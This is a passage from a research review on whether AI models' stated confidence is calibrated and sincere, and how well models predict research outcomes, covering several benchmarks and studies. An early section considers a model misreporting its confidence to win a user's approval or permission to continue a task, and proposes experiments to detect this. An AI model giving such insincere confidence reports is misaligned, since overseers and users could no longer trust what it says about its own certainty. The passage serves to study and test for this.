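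If agreement measures belief, the training taught the model to state 5% confidence in some answers that it firmly believed. The reports became more useful, but not necessarily more sincere. The training may also have changed what the model believes. To find out, Cacioli would have had to repeat the probe or the sampling after training and compare the results with the new reports.

### Evidence that a report is sincere

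Confident mistakes are the most informative cases for judging whether a model's stated confidence is sincere. When a model is sure of a right answer, a sincere report and an accurate one are both high. When it is sure of a wrong answer, a sincere report is still high, but one corrected from outside may be low. Researchers could select wrong answers that a model repeats under many rewordings and keeps giving when it could abstain, then check its stated confidence. A low report on these answers may be useful, but it doesn't express the state that produced the model's behavior.

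Researchers would have to choose the measure of internal confidence before looking at the reports. The choice of context alone can reverse a comparison, so someone who tried enough versions of the measure would probably find one that matched the reports. The measure also shouldn't be a probe trained only on correctness, because such a probe is trained to track the truth and will differ from the model's beliefs wherever they are wrong.

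Stakes can help separate confidence from caution. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is 80% sure and wants points should answer as long as

$$0.8 - 0.2c > 0, \quad \text{that is, as long as} \quad c < 4$$

A model that is 90% sure should keep answering until the penalty $c$ reaches 9. By varying the penalty, researchers can find where the model switches to abstaining and compare that point with the confidence it stated earlier. General caution would lower the switching points on all questions, but answers with higher stated confidence should still have higher switching points. If two answers with the same stated confidence regularly had very different switching points, the stated confidence would be missing something that affects whether the model answers.

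Steering experiments could go further by changing the model's confidence in one answer and leaving its confidence in others unchanged. If the stated number expresses the internal state, steering should shift the number and the switching point by corresponding amounts. The two steering experiments described above measured how often the model abstained, which is only part of this test.

All of these tests could still mislead if the model had no reason to misreport its confidence while researchers were watching. The adviser mixed sound and unsound proposals only because she wanted more of them funded. A convincing experiment would therefore also include cases where reporting a different confidence level would get the model something it has been trained to seek, such as a user's approval or permission to continue a task. Researchers would then check whether the report still matches the internal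 measure.

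## Judging which research ideas will work

Suppose a laboratory has 100 research proposals and can run only ten. One proposal in ten would succeed, and based on this rate, an AI assistant gives every proposal a 10% chance of success. The assistant is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but the laboratory still has to choose at random and can expect one success.

A badly calibrated model can be more help with the choice, as Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each, then spent about three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. After the researchers dropped 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, the model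 had settled nine of the remaining 87 (10.3%).

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The study measures both calibration and separation. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better), while a constant forecast of 10.3% would have had a Brier score of 0.093. The table implies a calibration error of about 0.267 and a resolution of only 0.010. But the AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems rated at 75% or more included four of the nine successes, while a random 17 would include fewer than two on average. A mathematician with time for 17 problems would therefore do better with this model than with the constant forecast, even though the constant forecast's Brier score is about a quarter of the model's.

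There were only nine successes, and five of them came from two sets of closely linked problems, so the AUROC could easily be off by 0.1 or more. The request may also have encouraged overconfidence. If the model couldn't find 100 problems with a 50% chance of success, it had to inflate some estimates to fill the list.

### Picking the better of two ideas

Other studies ask a model to compare two ideas and pick one. The share of correct picks measures separation, much like AUROC, and guessing would score 50%. It can't measure calibration, because the model doesn't give a probability with its pick.

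*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can predict which of two competing methods from AI conference papers did better on most of the benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did no better than guessing. On 45 harder pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five specialists. Counting only the specialist who did best on each topic raises the human score to 60.0%, only two pairs behind the model.

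Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got similar accuracy from a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Their model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, and these accuracies also measure separation.

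*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with neuroscientists at predicting study results. Its test, BrainBench, pairs the abstract of a recent article with a copy with altered results. The models picked the real abstract 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Each model's pick was the version whose wording was more predictable to the model, and the size of the difference served as its confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence for both the models and the neuroscientists, who rated their own confidence.

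Luo and colleagues therefore call both groups calibrated. But a difference in surprise isn't a probability, so it can't be compared with an observed frequency. They showed that confidence distinguishes right picks from wrong ones, which is separation rather than calibration. It is also unclear how much the models understand about the experiments. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench.

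Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" in the same loose way in *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Many questions require a number or a written answer, and accuracy was low. The 15 models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. But the experts knew which answers to trust. They rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. So humans and models had similar accuracy, but only the humans' ratings had much resolution. (For an overall accuracy of 20%, the experts can have given the top rating to only about a fifth of the questions.)

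### Predicting how much an idea will help

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured the ranking of ideas and the size of the predicted effects. Three models proposed and then implemented changes to working solutions for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. Five models predicted the new score for each change. The analysis covers 269 ideas and does not compare the models with humans.

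For each of the five models, Bansal and colleagues fitted a line to the predicted changes as a function of the actual ones. The line's $R^2$ measures separation. Every slope was below 1, and they conclude that all the models underestimate large changes.

That is true of someone who looks back from the outcomes. A user starts from the prediction and wants to know what will happen on average when a model predicts a change of a given size, which is the question that calibration answers. The slope in that direction follows from the published figures, because the two slopes multiply to $R^2$:

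$$\text{actual change per unit predicted} = \frac{R^2}{\text{predicted change per unit actual}}$$

| Model | $R^2$ | Predicted per unit actual | Actual per unit predicted (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

A calibrated model would have a 1 in the last column. All five are below 1, so their predictions, taken literally, were too large on average. When Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averages about 0.8. A calibrated model with the same $R^2$ would have had a published slope of 0.49, lower than Opus 5.5's 0.61, because a calibrated forecaster with incomplete information has to keep its predictions close to the average.

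Shrinking the predictions would fix this without changing their order, which matters more to someone choosing an experiment. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under a simple bell-curve model, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest yields about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

A model can also choose experiments well without stating any confidence. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments, seeing each result before designing the next, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each task, though the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. This efficiency score measures neither calibration nor separation, and it also depends on how well the model learns from earlier results.

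### Calibrated for one mix of questions

A calibration score describes a system together with a set of questions. Matta and colleagues define calibration for a confidence function paired with a distribution of questions. They note that a system calibrated on the whole set can be badly miscalibrated on parts of it.

Suppose a system says 80% on each of 1,000 questions. It is right on 680 of 800 easy ones (85%) and 120 of 200 hard ones (60%). Since it is right on 800 in total, it is calibrated overall. But it is underconfident by five percentage points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones. If a share $h$ of the questions is hard, its accuracy is

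$$0.85(1-h) + 0.60h = 0.85 - 0.25h$$

This equals 80% only when $h$ is 0.2. If hard questions made up 80% of the set, the system would be right 65% of the time and still report 80% confidence.

Now suppose only the easy questions have known answers. An evaluator who scores those sees an accuracy of 85%, concludes that the system is slightly underconfident, and raises its confidence to 85% on every question. This widens the gap between confidence and accuracy on the hard questions from 20 points to 25. Without assumptions about the 200 unchecked answers, the evaluator knows only that between 680 and 880 of the 1,000 answers are right.

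### Expert agreement in place of outcomes

Many AI safety proposals raise questions whose answers nobody can currently check, such as whether a project will reduce the risks from AI systems that don't exist yet. Without outcomes, evaluators can't compute calibration error or resolution. Coherence tests don't need outcomes, but coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Evaluators can score predictions on questions that do have known answers and extrapolate, or they can ask experts for their opinions.

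The *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) contains 92 pairs of AI-written safety proposals, and a model has to identify the one that an experienced safety researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. They converted the models' stated probabilities into picks and scored the picks. The result measures how well models predict expert preferences, which may differ from how well they identify proposals that will work.

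The 92 pairs of proposals are also unusually clear cases. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements one-on-one and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Before discussion, and with no filter on confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time on which of two proposals for the same question they preferred. A model's score on the clear cases is weak evidence of how well it would judge close ones, where a funder would probably want the most help.

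Even strong agreement wouldn't show that the experts are right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of something, such as a web page. They predicted the results of 50 tests and were right 48.5% of the time, or 49.3% when they were highly confident. But they agreed with one another so often that, statistically, the 15 counted as fewer than two independent judges. An AI trained to match their preferences would have done no better than guessing.

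### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

An evaluator who extrapolates can first try to match the two sets of questions. He sorts them into kinds, measures the accuracy $a_k$ on the checkable questions of each kind, and weights it by that kind's share $w_k$ of the uncheckable questions:

$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

In the example above, if 70% of the uncheckable questions were hard, the estimate would be 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.60, or 67.5%. This works only if each kind of question also occurs among the checkable ones and is equally difficult there. He could use expert ratings to define the kinds. Sehwag and colleagues found that models were more accurate on questions that human experts considered more predictable, although the models' own ratings did not predict their accuracy. But the A/B tests show that he would first have to check whether experts in his field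 can judge how predictable a question is.

Journals favor successes, so questions taken from papers will include a smaller share of failures than proposals do. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that language models also pick up this bias from their training papers and overestimate the chance of success. It proposes testing this on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, including ones that failed.

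Resolution within each kind of question shows whether a system can do more than recognize which kind it is facing. If the system in the example said 85% on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, its resolution would be 0.01 overall but zero within each kind. *TASTE* shows how much this can matter. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That sample is tiny, but a funder comparing several proposals for one problem needs this kind of judgment. Baig and colleagues attribute part of the difference to models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

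To measure how confidence transfers, an evaluator can recalibrate a system on all but one kind of question, test it on the kind left out, and repeat this for each kind. The results so far suggest that he should expect large differences:

- RLCR, the training method with a Brier penalty, gave much better calibration on the test it trained for than on others.
- Matta and colleagues found that the good calibration reported in earlier work did not hold on their harder factual questions.
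- In the machine-learning experiments, the $R^2$ of Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.94 on detecting toxic comments to 0.39 on dog breeds, and that of GPT-6 Astra from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another.
- Wen and colleagues' system fell from 77% on published ideas to 63.6% on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ones. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Mule and colleagues had more favorable results. Their model's ability to pick the better idea carried over to fields outside language processing and to a test set that Wen and colleagues had built. This is evidence about separation, but a system can still rank ideas well in a new field while its probabilities become badly wrong. Uncheckable questions may also differ more from every checkable kind than the checkable kinds differ from one another. If so, even a good result on every omitted kind would overstate how well the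 system does on uncheckable questions.

Some questions can't be checked now but can be checked later. The laboratory with 100 proposals can record the assistant's probability of success for each one before work begins, then compare the probabilities with the results. It should also run a few proposals chosen at random, so that it can check the low ratings too. This takes a long time when one proposal in ten succeeds, since even 20 random proposals would yield only about two successes.
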